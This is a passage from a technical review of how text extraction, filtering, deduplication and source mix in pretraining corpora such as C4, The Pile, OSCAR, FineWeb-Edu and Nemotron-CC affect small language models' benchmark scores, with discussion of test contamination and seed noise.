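None of the eight common benchmarks for small models requires the model to write code, and most contain little technical text. A developer who chose a corpus by its average score on these benchmarks could therefore end up with a model much less familiar with code and not notice. C4 carries the same risk because it contains almost no code, though this experiment did not include it.

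Gao and colleagues measured how well their models predicted code but did not test whether they could write working programs. The test passages came from the same 22 sources as The Pile's training text, so the Pile model had already trained on text in the same formats. The researchers took the result on DM Mathematics as a sign of better mathematical ability, although software generated those problems from templates, and learning the templates alone would improve prediction.

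CC-100 and raw Common Crawl rank differently on two tests drawn from Wikipedia, which suggests that formatting can matter a lot. Lower scores are better on both tests. CC-100 had a perplexity of 8.3 against raw Common Crawl's 11.8 on WikiText, a standard test made from Wikipedia articles, but it did worse on The Pile's own sample of Wikipedia, with 1.18 bits per byte against 1.03.

A model trained on raw Common Crawl predicted text from 21 of The Pile's 22 sources better than one trained on CC-100, despite scoring six points lower on LAMBADA. Gao and colleagues suspected the cause was CC-100's filter, which discarded pages that were too similar to Wikipedia or too different from it. Such a filter removes junk, but also much of the code and mathematics on the web.

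### An encyclopedia against everyday speech

Large corpora mix many kinds of text, so it is hard to tell what each kind teaches a model. In *Different Corpora, Different Skills?*, Vaira, Chavales and Nugues (2026) used two small corpora with almost opposite styles. One was the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, whose articles average more than 1,000 words. The other was the text for the 2026 BabyLM challenge, a contest in training models on about as many words as a child hears. This text includes speech to children, dialogue and simple Wikipedia articles, and its documents average fewer than nine words.

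The researchers took samples of 10 million and 37 million words from each corpus. They trained larger models, with 360 or 705 million parameters, and "student" models with 58 million. They trained some students on the text alone and others also to match the larger models' predictions, a technique called distillation. Ten pairs of models, each trained with two random seeds, gave 20 comparisons.

BabyLM text won all 20 comparisons on BLiMP, by 6.0 to 10.8 points. BLiMP tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a similar ungrammatical one. *Britannica* won 18 of 20 comparisons on Entity Tracking, where the model reads a short text about objects being moved between boxes and has to pick the correct description of the result.

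BabyLM text had one unfair advantage. Its many short documents need many more boundary markers, and its tokenizer also split words differently, so the same number of words came to 1.37 times as many tokens. The researchers therefore retrained four of the BabyLM models for only as many steps as their *Britannica* counterparts. All leads below are in points, for models trained on 10 million words:

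| Model | BabyLM lead on BLiMP: seed 1 / seed 2 / matched steps | *Britannica* lead on Entity Tracking: seed 1 / seed 2 / matched steps |
|---|---|---|
| 360M | 8.2 / 8.0 / 7.5 | 8.4 / 8.1 / 5.6 |
| 705M (GPT-2 design) | 7.7 / 8.2 / 6.5 | 8.0 / 16.5 / 11.1 |
| 58M, distilled | 7.1 / 8.2 / 5.5 | 22.3 / 17.0 / 20.7 |
| 58M, not distilled | 6.9 / 9.0 / 5.8 | 3.0 / −6.5 / −1.3 |

The grammar result is reliable. It holds in all four models after controlling for the amount of training, and in all ten pairs the lead differs by at most 2.1 points between the two seeds. The control did not equalise the number of different tokens in each corpus.

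Entity Tracking is far less stable. For the 705M model trained on 37 million words, *Britannica* led by 13.7 points with one seed and trailed by 7.4 with the other. Two seeds are too few to estimate the typical gap. The 20 comparisons also aren't independent, because they all use the same two corpora and the students were distilled from the larger models.

The scores are another reason for caution, because random guessing gives 20% on this test and eight of the ten BabyLM models scored below that with the first seed. Part of *Britannica*'s lead therefore comes from the BabyLM models choosing wrong answers more often than chance. The distilled student also scored lower with more *Britannica* text, getting 37.1% after training on 10 million words and 21.8% after training on 37 million.

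Vaira and colleagues suggest that long, formal articles with a stable topic teach a model to keep track of things, but they present this as an observation that needs testing. *Sample-Efficient Language Modeling with Linear Attention and Lightweight Enhancements* (Haller, Golde and Akbik, 2025) reports an earlier experiment that counts against it. It compared the 2025 BabyLM text with a more polished corpus that contained more educational web pages, stories and encyclopedia articles. With about 100 million words of training text, the model scored 34.8% on Entity Tracking using the BabyLM text and 14.7% using the more polished corpus. With 10 million words, the scores were almost equal, at 40.0% and 39.5%. The model design was different, but written prose evidently doesn't guarantee a high score.

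### How much of an advantage is overlap with the tests?

A corpus can also favour a benchmark by containing its questions, which researchers call contamination. Elazar and colleagues searched C4, OSCAR 22.01, The Pile and a fourth corpus for the test questions of 82 datasets. They counted a question as contaminated if all its parts occurred in the same document. For a test that asks whether one sentence follows from another, both sentences had to be there, in any order. They ignored the answers, which can take many forms, and skipped tests with a single input, such as a sentence from a film review, because it could easily turn up by chance.

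The table gives the percentage of test questions found in each corpus:

| Test | C4 | OSCAR 22.01 | The Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiC (does a word have the same meaning in two sentences?) | 64.43 | 49.43 | 18.57 |
| Winograd Schema Challenge (what does a pronoun refer to?) | 29.30 | 30.40 | 32.23 |
| AESLC (write the subject line of an email) | 1.57 | 0.31 | 45.49 |
| BoolQ | 0.00 | 3.05 | 0.00 |
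| COPA | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| MRPC | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| RTE | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| PIQA | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| WinoGrande | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

For 67 of the 82 test datasets, the overlap was below 5% in each of the corpora. High overlap often comes from a shared source. For example, AESLC consists of Enron emails, and The Pile includes a large collection of Enron emails.

These counts make copied questions an unlikely explanation for the BigScience results. Memorising copied questions can raise a score by at most the share of the questions that the corpus contains. For PIQA, this would be 0.06 points, while C4 led The Pile by 3.9. On pronoun questions, The Pile has the most overlap, yet the model trained on it scored lowest. C4 contains nearly two-thirds of WiC, but none of the three models did much better than guessing on it. The comparison is approximate because Elazar and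 colleagues searched for the official test questions, while the harness scores several of these tasks on a separate set whose answers are public.

Exact matching also misses reworded test questions and web pages that a question was based on. In experiments for *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024), slightly altered copies of test examples still inflated scores. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on much larger models, used a looser search for short shared passages and estimated a large gain from overlap on PIQA and HellaSwag. For Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, it found 52% overlap and almost no gain. These estimates compare scores on overlapping and clean questions, so they can mislead if the overlapping questions are easier for other reasons.

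Retraining gives better evidence. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) added between one and 3,162 copies of a mathematics test to a clean corpus. The resulting gains vanished when the problems were reworded or their numbers changed, so the models had memorised the answers. Real corpora overlap much less with benchmarks. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) searched DCLM, a large web corpus, for documents that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark, and removed the only 0.13% that did. Models with 1.34 billion parameters, retrained on the remaining text, still benefited from the filter that the paper studies.

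Apparently nobody has done the same for C4, OSCAR and The Pile. LAMBADA would be the best place to start, because Elazar and colleagues did not search for it and its passages come from BookCorpus, a collection of novels that The Pile includes in expanded form. The Pile led C4 on LAMBADA by ten points in the BigScience study, but led CC-100 by only 0.4 points in the original Pile experiment, in which Gao and colleagues had removed overlapping passages. Overlap is only one possible reason for the difference, since C4 and CC-100 are different corpora and BigScience trained its models on far more text. Training one model on The Pile with BookCorpus's novels and another without them would show how much the novels contribute to the score.

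## What in a corpus causes the score differences?

The Pile, C4 and OSCAR differ in four ways that could affect scores: how their makers extracted text from web pages, what they filtered out, how they removed duplicate text, and which sources they used. Because the finished corpora differ in all four ways at once, researchers isolate the effect of each by training models on versions of one corpus that differ in a single step.

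### Getting text out of web pages

The plain text that Common Crawl provides contains many menus and adverts. Extraction tools instead work from the HTML of each page and are designed to keep only the main content. One of them, jusText, splits a page into blocks and classifies each block by its length, links and share of common words such as "the" and "of". Trafilatura applies a broader set of rules and is also designed to keep lists, tables and comments. Resiliparse uses simpler rules and runs faster.

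Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2025), in *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)*, trained models with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens from each kind of extraction. They filtered the pages only by web address and language, then averaged the scores over nine benchmarks:

| Extraction | Average score |
|---|---|
| Common Crawl's ready-made text | 40.6 |
| Resiliparse | 44.0 |
| Trafilatura | 44.3 |
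| jusText | 44.7 |

They don't estimate the noise, but a deficit of 3.5 to 4 points is several times the noise in similar experiments. In a separate trial, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024, *The FineWeb Datasets*) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens, two models for each version of the text. The models trained on trafilatura's text also scored clearly higher than those trained on the ready-made text.

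The choice among the three tools matters much less. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, used each tool on the same web pages, applied the same filters and deduplication, and trained 1-billion-parameter models on 29 billion tokens. In single runs, trafilatura led Resiliparse by 29.6 to 28.5 on their aggregate score. Averaged over three runs each, the scores were 28.6 and 28.3 (standard deviations 1.0 and 0.7), so most of the lead disappeared.

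Similar scores can still come from very different text. Li and colleagues found that 61% of the pages that passed the filters did so with only one of the three extraction tools. The filters act on the extracted text, so a page can pass with one tool and fail with another. Extraction also damages tables and code more than ordinary prose. Models with 7 billion parameters, larger than those considered here, scored 11.9% on questions about tables when trained on text from Resiliparse, 3.7% with trafilatura and 1.6% with jusText, which usually deletes tables. The common benchmarks for small models would not reveal this difference on tables.

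Better extraction may still help a little. *Dripper* (2025) describes a tool in which a small language model labels each block of a page as main content or not. On nearly 8,000 annotated pages, its output had an overlap score of 0.88 with the correct text, compared with 0.64 for trafilatura's. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on 63 billion tokens of Dripper's text averaged 50.8% over 13 tasks, compared with 49.7% for a model trained on trafilatura's text. With one run each, the 1.1-point difference could be noise.

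Extraction explains less of the score differences among the three older corpora than the four-point effect suggests. C4 and OSCAR both start from Common Crawl's already extracted text, so extraction can't explain why one scores higher than the other. Pile-CC, the web part of The Pile, uses jusText, so any effect of extraction should favour The Pile. C4's later filtering also makes up for some of the poor extraction, because it keeps only lines that end in punctuation, which removes most menus and buttons.

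### One cleaning procedure on four corpora

The most direct evidence on filtering and deduplication comes from the RefinedWeb study. Penedo and colleagues ran OSCAR 21.09, OSCAR 22.01, C4 and The Pile through the cleaning software they had written for their own corpus. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on four versions of each corpus: as released, filtered, deduplicated, and both filtered and deduplicated.

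The software filters in three stages:

1. It drops documents that repeat the same lines, paragraphs or phrases too often.
2. It drops documents with an abnormal length, too many symbols or other signs that the text is not natural language.
3. It deletes or trims leftover lines such as "3 likes" or "Read more...", and drops the whole document if the flagged lines contain more than 5% of its words.

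The team had to loosen some of these rules for The Pile, which would otherwise have lost books and code.

Deduplication has two parts. The first, MinHash, looks for documents that are nearly the same. Suppose two branches of a shop have 300-word web pages that differ only in the name of the town, a single word in the middle. Each page has 296 overlapping sequences of five words. Only the five sequences with the town's name differ, so the pages share 291 out of 301 different sequences. Their similarity is

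J = shared sequences ÷ all different sequences = 291 ÷ 301 = 0.97.

Calculating J for every pair of pages in a web crawl would take too long, so MinHash estimates it from short signatures. A hash function turns each sequence into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same sequence. The software keeps only the smallest number for each page. The two shop pages get the same smallest number if the smallest number across both pages comes from one of their 291 shared sequences, which happens with probability 0.97.

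Penedo and colleagues repeated this with 9,000 hash functions, in 450 groups of 20. Two pages count as duplicates if all 20 numbers match in at least one group, which has the probability

P = 1 − (1 − J²⁰)⁴⁵⁰.

This is practically 100% for the shop pages, 76% for pages with a similarity of 0.75, and only 0.04% for pages with a similarity of 0.5. The software then keeps one randomly chosen page from each cluster of duplicates. (It works with tokens instead of words, but the principle is the same.)

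MinHash misses a passage that two otherwise different pages share, such as a 60-token copyright notice under both a recipe and a football report. The second part, exact-substring deduplication, finds these passages. The software joins all documents into one long text and sorts every position in it by the text that follows, which puts identical passages next to each other. In "the cat sat and the cat ran", for example, "the cat ran" and "the cat sat and..." are adjacent in the sorted list, so the software can detect that "the cat" is repeated. It deletes repeated passages of at least 50 tokens wherever they occur, so the notice is removed from both the recipe and the football report.

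The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the change from the released version and the share of text removed:

| Corpus | As released | Filtered | Deduplicated | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 55.7 | 56.2 (+0.5; 16% removed) | 55.9 (+0.2; 8%) | 56.4 (+0.7; 18%) |
| OSCAR 21.09 | 55.0 | 55.4 (+0.4; 25%) | 55.6 (+0.6; 11%) | 55.5 (+0.5; 28%) |
| The Pile | 53.4 | 54.2 (+0.8; 27%) | 54.5 (+1.1; 45%) | 55.2 (+1.8; 66%) |
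| OSCAR 22.01 | 52.7 | 52.3 (−0.4; 40%) | 55.6 (+2.9; 61%) | 55.4 (+2.7; 62%) |
| RefinedWeb | 52.7 | 54.3 (+1.6; 51%) | – | 56.2 (+3.5; 75%) |

(For RefinedWeb, "as released" means the extracted English text before filtering. The team's software couldn't deduplicate that version on its own.)

Penedo and colleagues concluded that deduplication helps consistently, while filters may need adjusting for each source. Deduplication raised the scores of all four outside corpora, and the gain grew with the share of text removed. Filtering showed no such pattern; for example, it removed 40% of OSCAR 22.01, and the score fell slightly.

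Most of these changes are small compared with the noise in a difference between two single runs, which is about 0.98 points based on the Falcon team's estimate. Among the single steps, only deduplicating OSCAR 22.01 made a clearly larger difference, at three times the noise. The gains from both steps together, 2.7 points for OSCAR 22.01 and 3.5 for RefinedWeb, are also well above the noise. The 0.4-point drop after filtering OSCAR 22.01 is less than half the noise, so it isn't good evidence that the filters did harm, but it does suggest that they removed a great deal of text for no benefit.

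Across the four outside corpora, deduplication gained 1.2 points on average, about 2.4 times the noise in such an average, and filtering gained 0.3 points, which is less than the noise. But most of the deduplication gain came from OSCAR 22.01. Without it, the average gain falls to 0.6 points, or 1.1 times the noise. The experiment strongly supports deduplicating a corpus for the first time, but gives much weaker support for doing it again.

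### Which filters made C4 good at HellaSwag?

The RefinedWeb filters may have raised scores only a little because C4, The Pile's web pages and, to a lesser extent, OSCAR had already been partly cleaned. On RefinedWeb's own barely processed text, the same filters raised scores by 1.6 points with 1-billion-parameter models and 0.8 points with 3-billion-parameter models.

Raffel and colleagues found a similar benefit in 2019, when they compared C4 with a version filtered only by language detection. They pretrained a 220-million-parameter T5 model on about 34 billion tokens of each, then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on examples of each test task. C4 scored higher on all seven measures. It led by 1.8 points on GLUE and 3.3 on SuperGLUE, two collections of language tests, and by 2.1 on SQuAD, which has questions about Wikipedia passages. The other version also kept the repeated text that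 C4 removes, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of filtering from that of deduplication.

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on versions of C4 and The Pile that differed in filtering, age and sources. Filtering for quality generally improved benchmark scores even though it left less text, and varied sources such as books and web pages helped too. These scores come largely from fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning can teach a model a task's format or correct a bias toward one answer, so score differences between fine-tuned models may not appear in the zero-shot tests used in the BigScience and RefinedWeb studies.

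The FineWeb team took C4's rules apart one by one. They had noticed that C4, despite its age, still beat their cleaned web text on some benchmarks, especially HellaSwag. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues therefore went back to the April 2019 crawl that C4 came from, extracted the text with trafilatura, and applied the basic filters and MinHash. They then added C4's rules separately and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens of each version:

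| Rule added | Share of tokens removed | Effect on HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Lines must end in punctuation | about 30% | largest gain from a single rule |
| Drop pages with a curly bracket | 2.8% | small gain |
| Word-length limits | 4.3% | small gain |
| All rules except punctuation | about 7% | larger gain than punctuation alone |
| All rules | – | matches C4 |

The last row shows that adding C4's rules to ordinary cleaned text was enough to reproduce C4's HellaSwag score, so its strength on that test seems to come from the rules rather than from the pages in that month's crawl. OSCAR uses none of these rules, which fits C4's large HellaSwag lead over OSCAR in Muennighoff and colleagues' repeated runs.

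The rules could work by removing clutter or by changing the mix of topics and formats, and this experiment doesn't separate the two. A punctuation rule removes menus, but it also removes poems, tables, lists and code. Filters can therefore shift a corpus towards the kind of prose in HellaSwag, much as Wettig and colleagues found for a filter that selects educational pages.

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues thought the punctuation rule removed too much text, so they looked for filters that would remove less. They compared a better and a worse sample of web text on more than 50 statistics, such as average line length, turned the clearest differences into 16 candidate filters, and kept the three that helped most. One drops pages where no more than 12% of the lines end in punctuation. It removes 10% of the tokens, compared with 30% for the original rule. Another drops pages with many repeated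 lines, and the third drops pages with many very short lines. Together, the three filters removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average score by about one point, which put the corpus ahead of C4.

### When does removing repeats help?

Penedo and colleagues also compared ways of deduplicating an early version of RefinedWeb. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens and averaged accuracy on LAMBADA, PIQA and HellaSwag:

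| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| No deduplication | 43.5 |
| Exact matching, repeated passages kept but not used as prediction targets | 45.8 |
| MinHash | 46.6 |
| MinHash, then exact matching with repeated passages cut | 47.1 |
| Exact matching, repeated passages cut | 47.2 |
| Exact matching, any document with a repeated passage dropped | 47.8 |

Every deduplication method beat no deduplication by at least 2.3 points on the three-task average. The noise in a difference between two runs is about 0.7 points, so the benefit is real. The ranking of the methods is less certain. The RefinedWeb paper concludes that MinHash alone is insufficient because it scored lower than exact matching, which cuts repeated passages, but that difference was only 0.7 points, about the size of the noise. RefinedWeb combines the two methods partly because MinHash is easier to run on a very large crawl and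 leaves less text for the slower exact matching.

Repetition alone does surprisingly little damage, so making room for new pages may not fully explain why removing duplicates helps. When Raffel and colleagues trained T5 on a small piece of C4 repeated 64 times, its fine-tuned scores hardly changed: GLUE fell from 83.3 to 82.9 and SuperGLUE rose from 71.4 to 72.0. The scores dropped sharply only with 1,024 or more repeats.

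Web pages are duplicated very unevenly. A good article may appear once or twice, while a spam page or template can appear hundreds of thousands of times. Deduplication reduces each set of copies to one page, so it also acts as a quality filter. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues suggested that most of the benefit comes from removing these very large sets of copies.

The FineWeb team first deduplicated 96 Common Crawl snapshots together, starting with the newest and working backwards. A page in an old snapshot survived only if no similar page appeared in a newer one. This removed up to 90% of the text from the oldest snapshots, yet a model trained on 350 billion tokens of the result scored barely higher than one trained on text that had not been deduplicated. To find out why, the team trained one model on the 10% of a 2013 snapshot that had survived and another on the discarded text, after removing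 repeats within it. The model trained on the discarded text scored higher. The surviving pages had more adverts, keyword lists and badly formatted text, probably because good pages tend to stay online and reappear in later crawls.

Deduplicating each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens instead of 4 trillion and matched RefinedWeb's scores. Removing more repeats therefore doesn't always improve a corpus, even though in the RefinedWeb trial on four corpora, scores rose more when deduplication removed a larger share of the corpus.

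The benefit of deduplication is less clear for The Pile. EleutherAI trained its Pythia models, which have from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on both the original Pile and a version deduplicated with MinHash, and the scores were nearly the same. Penedo and colleagues found the deduplicated version slightly ahead on the tasks they chose. They offered several explanations for their own larger gain of 1.1 points, including that repeats in chosen sources may be less harmful than web spam, and that their software removed 45% of The Pile while EleutherAI's removed 30%. Noise of about one point is also enough to explain the difference.

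Deduplicating The Pile also changes its mix of sources, because it removes the deliberate extra copies of Wikipedia, research papers and books. The 1.1-point gain may therefore come partly from a larger share of ordinary web pages.

Trials from 2025 mostly support deduplication but show that its benefit varies. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that removing exact repeated passages from FineWeb, which had already been deduplicated with MinHash, consistently raised the scores of a 1.4-billion-parameter model over a run of 350 billion tokens. In *FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual successor to FineWeb, MinHash improved scores in most of the languages tested, but the size of the gain varied widely and had no clear relation to how much text a language had. Gowtham and colleagues compared four combinations of methods, whose average scores ranged from 47.8 to 49.2. Without repeated runs, that difference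 is too small to establish which combination is best.

### Replacing web pages with books, papers and conversations

The remaining possible cause is the mix of sources, on which Gao and colleagues based their case for The Pile. The Falcon team tested whether replacing some well-cleaned web text with chosen sources improves scores.

Almazrouei and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens, starting from RefinedWeb. They replaced 1%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the web text with one of three categories:

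- books, from Project Gutenberg
- conversations, including Reddit, Hacker News, Stack Overflow, chat logs and film subtitles
- technical text, consisting of research papers, biomedical abstracts and patents

They filtered and deduplicated these sources in much the same way as the web text, so that differences in cleaning wouldn't decide the result.

None of the replacements significantly improved the average score. Scores fell noticeably once books or technical text made up more than half of the corpus. Conversations lowered scores the least, even when they made up the whole corpus. The team suggested this was because conversations were the most varied category, or because their questions, answers and instructions were closest to the test tasks.

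"No significant gain" does not rule out a modest one. The team compared the scores with a band of three standard deviations on either side of the web-only model's score. If the noise was close to the 0.69 points measured for their web-data tasks, the band extended about two points in each direction, so a one-point gain, respectable in this field, would have fallen within it.

The two teams also measured entirely different things:

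| | The Pile experiment | The Falcon experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the text | 22 sources together, compared with two web corpora | one category at a time, added to RefinedWeb |
| Tests | prediction of text from The Pile's own sources, WikiText, LAMBADA | HellaSwag, WinoGrande, PIQA, BoolQ, COPA, ARC, SciQ |
| Result | much better prediction of technical text, code and Wikipedia; LAMBADA about equal to the cleaned web corpus | no significant gain; losses with more than 50% books or technical text |

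They have no test in common. The Falcon tasks require little legal, medical or programming knowledge, and Almazrouei and colleagues acknowledge that specialised text would probably help on specialised tasks. They also left LAMBADA out of this experiment, although its passages come from novels and The Pile did best on it in the BigScience study. The books they used were a poor match for LAMBADA anyway, because the Project Gutenberg collection consists of works published before 1919.

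The Falcon team's experiment also didn't test variety. A corpus that is 75% patents and papers is less varied than the web text it replaces, so a drop in scores isn't evidence against mixing 22 sources, as The Pile does. By the team's count, The Pile is about 40% technical text and 15% books. Each share is below the 50% at which scores began to fall, but the team didn't test combinations of categories. Gao and colleagues compared The Pile with web corpora weaker than RefinedWeb.

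A separate Falcon experiment suggests that the code in The Pile does not lower scores on English tests much. Replacing 5% of the training text with code lowered the average over nine tasks from 53.7% to 53.6%. The average over LAMBADA, HellaSwag and PIQA fell from 49.2% to 48.5%, mostly because of HellaSwag. The Pile is 7.6% code, slightly more than in this experiment.

A corpus that closely matches one test can raise a benchmark's average score, as happened in the T5 experiments. Pretraining on Wikipedia and a collection of novels gave a SuperGLUE score of 73.2, compared with 71.4 for C4. Raffel and colleagues attributed almost all of the difference to MultiRC, a reading test with many passages from fiction, where the share of questions answered completely correctly rose from 26% to 51%. Pretraining on news text similarly raised the score on a test about news articles from 68% to 74%. These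 scores also come from fine-tuned models, but the pattern resembles The Pile's advantage on LAMBADA.

### How much of the gap does cleaning explain?

If differences in filtering and deduplication caused the gaps between the corpora, the gaps should close once every corpus has been through the same software. New calculations from the RefinedWeb team's scores show how far they did:

| Gap in points | As released | Filtered | Deduplicated | Both |
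|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 over The Pile | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| C4 over OSCAR 21.09 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| C4 over OSCAR 22.01 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| OSCAR 21.09 over OSCAR 22.01 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The clearest evidence is in the last row, where the two OSCAR releases were 2.3 points apart before deduplication and had the same score after it. Repeated text is therefore enough to explain why the newer release scored lower, even though its makers had also changed how they sorted pages by language.

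Cleaning removed about half of C4's lead over The Pile and two-thirds of its lead over OSCAR 22.01, but none of its small lead over OSCAR 21.09. These fractions are rough because a change in a lead depends on four training runs, which gives it noise of about 1.4 points. That is more than the 1.1 points by which C4's lead over The Pile shrank, so cleaning could account for nearly all of that lead or very little of it.

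Penedo and colleagues suspected that the remaining differences came from flaws in the original extraction and processing, which later cleaning couldn't repair. A more specific possible cause for OSCAR is that it was never filtered with C4's own rules. One of those rules requires every line to end in punctuation, and the shared software doesn't include it. This explanation is plausible because C4's rules improved HellaSwag scores in the FineWeb trial, even on text that had already been through similar filters.

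Poor text extraction is a less convincing explanation for The Pile's scores, because its web pages were extracted more cleanly than C4's. Its mix of sources is a more convincing explanation, because even after cleaning it had many papers, patents and court opinions, while the tests behind these scores mostly cover everyday situations and school science. On BigScience's 25 tasks, which include LAMBADA, The Pile had matched C4 without extra cleaning.

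## How much do newer corpora gain, and how does that compare with other changes?

Better cleaning of C4, OSCAR and The Pile changed benchmark scores by three points at most, and often by less than one. Developers have since used language models to choose web pages or rewrite them. Three corpora made this way, FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-baseline and Nemotron-CC-HQ, are now the usual standards for comparison.

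### How the newer corpora were made

FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues had Llama 3 70B, a large model from Meta, grade about 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Grading trillions of tokens this way would have cost far too much, so they trained a small classifier to predict the grades and ran it over all of FineWeb. They kept the pages that scored at least 3, which made up less than a tenth of the text.

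DCLM-baseline starts with Common Crawl pages cleaned by rules much like RefinedWeb's. It contains the 10% of those pages that a fastText classifier rated most similar to two kinds of helpful text: answers to instructions, mostly written by a language model, and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The classifier was trained to tell these texts from ordinary web pages.

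To build Nemotron-CC-HQ, Nvidia combined scores from several classifiers, so a page could qualify in more than one way. A language model then rewrote the best pages as question-and-answer pairs, summaries and lists of facts. The corpus contains both the original and the rewritten pages.

### Where C4 and The Pile stand now

In *open-sci-ref-0.01*, Nezhurina, Franke and colleagues (2025) trained models with 0.13 to 1.7 billion parameters on eight corpora, including C4 and The Pile but not OSCAR. Each main run used 300 billion tokens, and the largest models also trained on 1 trillion tokens of the three strongest corpora. The aggregate score covers ten tasks from the earlier comparisons plus CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge with five options per question.

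A revised version of the paper ranks nine corpora. The table gives average accuracies in percent for models with 1.7 billion parameters after 300 billion tokens:

| Corpus | Main contents | Average | Lead over The Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-CC-HQ | selected and rewritten web pages | 64 | +10 |
| DCLM-baseline | selected web pages | 59 | +5 |
| FineWeb-Edu | educational web pages | 57 | +3 |
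| MixtureVitae | mostly openly licensed text, with instructions | 56 | +2 |
| HPLT 2.0 (English) | cleaned web pages | 56 | +2 |
| SlimPajama | web pages, books, papers and code | 55 | +1 |
| The Pile | 22 sources | 54 | – |
| Comma-0.1 | openly licensed text | 50 | −4 |
| CommonCorpus (English) | openly licensed text | 47 | −7 |

Each model was trained once, and the paper gives no estimate of seed noise. DCLM-baseline and Nemotron-CC-HQ lead by much more than the noise in similar experiments, which is about one point. The order from FineWeb-Edu down to The Pile is less certain.

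C4 is missing from this ranking. Its published average of 54.8%, from a table in which the team checked its training settings, isn't comparable with The Pile's 54% because it leaves out three of the eleven tasks (BoolQ, PIQA and CommonsenseQA). *open-sci-ref 0.01* (2025), the team's announcement on the website of the research group LAION, lists C4's scores on the other eight tasks, and their mean of 54.75% matches the published average. If C4 scored about as well on the three missing tasks as FineWeb-Edu did, its eleven-task average would be between 54% and 55%, not clearly different from The Pile's.

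Even that estimate combines scores from two versions of the experiment. FineWeb-Edu's eleven-task average for the same model size and token count rose from 54.6% in the first version to 56.6% in the revision, and neither document explains the change. C4's score comes from the first version, so an updated score might also be higher.

The shared settings may also favour some corpora. Nezhurina and colleagues chose the learning rate and other settings using test runs on only C4 and FineWeb-Edu. The tokenizer was originally fitted to The Pile, which gives that corpus an advantage.

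### The same average from different strengths

In the first version, training on C4 and FineWeb-Edu gave nearly equal scores over the eight tasks (54.8% and 54.9%). The team also tested two models from Hugging Face, which made FineWeb. These models have the same number of parameters, and each trained on 350 billion tokens of one of the two corpora.

| Task | C4 | FineWeb-Edu | Difference | Hugging Face: C4 | Hugging Face: FineWeb-Edu | Difference |
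|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 34 | 44 | +10 | 32 | 46 | +14 |
| ARC Easy | 67 | 75 | +8 | 66 | 77 | +11 |
| OpenBookQA | 40 | 42 | +2 | 30 | 37 | +7 |
| MMLU | 26 | 26 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| WinoGrande | 63 | 61 | −2 | 58 | 58 | 0 |
| HellaSwag | 68 | 63 | −5 | 64 | 62 | −2 |
| COPA | 81 | 76 | −5 | 74 | 78 | +4 |
| LAMBADA | 59 | 52 | −7 | 56 | 50 | −6 |
| Average | 54.8 | 54.9 | +0.1 | 50.6 | 54.1 | +3.5 |

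FineWeb-Edu scores clearly higher on school science in both pairs and lower on LAMBADA, as expected from a filter that selects lessons over stories. The averages are much less consistent, with a tie in one pair and a lead of 3.5 points in the other. A developer who needs a model for science questions has good reason to choose FineWeb-Edu, even when the averages are tied.

### Two tests account for most of Nemotron's lead

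The first version of the study gave Nemotron-CC-HQ a huge lead over DCLM-baseline after 1 trillion tokens. Its scores were higher by a combined 93 points over the eleven tasks:

93 ÷ 11 = 8.5 points.

But 26 of those 93 points came from MMLU and 43 from CommonsenseQA. Without these two tests, the lead is

(93 − 26 − 43) ÷ 9 = 2.7 points.

The revised scores reduce the lead further:

| Scores after 1 trillion tokens | Nemotron-CC-HQ | DCLM-baseline | FineWeb-Edu |
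|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 52 | 40 | 32 |
| CommonsenseQA | 60 | 47 | 23 |
| LAMBADA | 61 | 70 | 58 |
| ARC Challenge | 53 | 48 | 50 |
| HellaSwag | 74 | 74 | 70 |
| Average of 11 tasks | 66.7 | 63.6 | 59.9 |
| Average without MMLU and CommonsenseQA | 69.1 | 68.1 | 67.1 |

(The averages are new calculations from the rounded task scores.)

Nemotron-CC-HQ leads DCLM-baseline by an average of 3.1 points across all eleven tasks and 1.0 across nine. The one-point difference could easily be noise, since it comes from a single run on each corpus. Within the nine-task average, Nemotron-CC-HQ trails by nine points on LAMBADA.

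The two tests that behave so differently from the rest both require the model to pick a lettered option. A model that knows an answer but hasn't learned to give it as a letter will score close to chance (20% on CommonsenseQA). In its announcement, the team attributes Nemotron-CC-HQ's advantage to its many rewritten, instruction-like texts, which make a model familiar with multiple-choice questions.

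This explanation fits the scores after 300 billion tokens, when most of the other corpora were still near chance on MMLU. Wettig and colleagues presumably scored the text of the answers and not just the letters, which would also explain why their smaller models scored above 30% after much less training.

According to the announcement, a model learns this format only if its corpus includes instruction-like samples, and DCLM-baseline and FineWeb-Edu lack them. The revised scores weaken this claim, because DCLM-baseline rose from 24% to 40% on MMLU and from 19% to 47% on CommonsenseQA with no rewritten text. Its classifier selected pages that resemble answers to instructions, so the ordinary web may have supplied enough of them.

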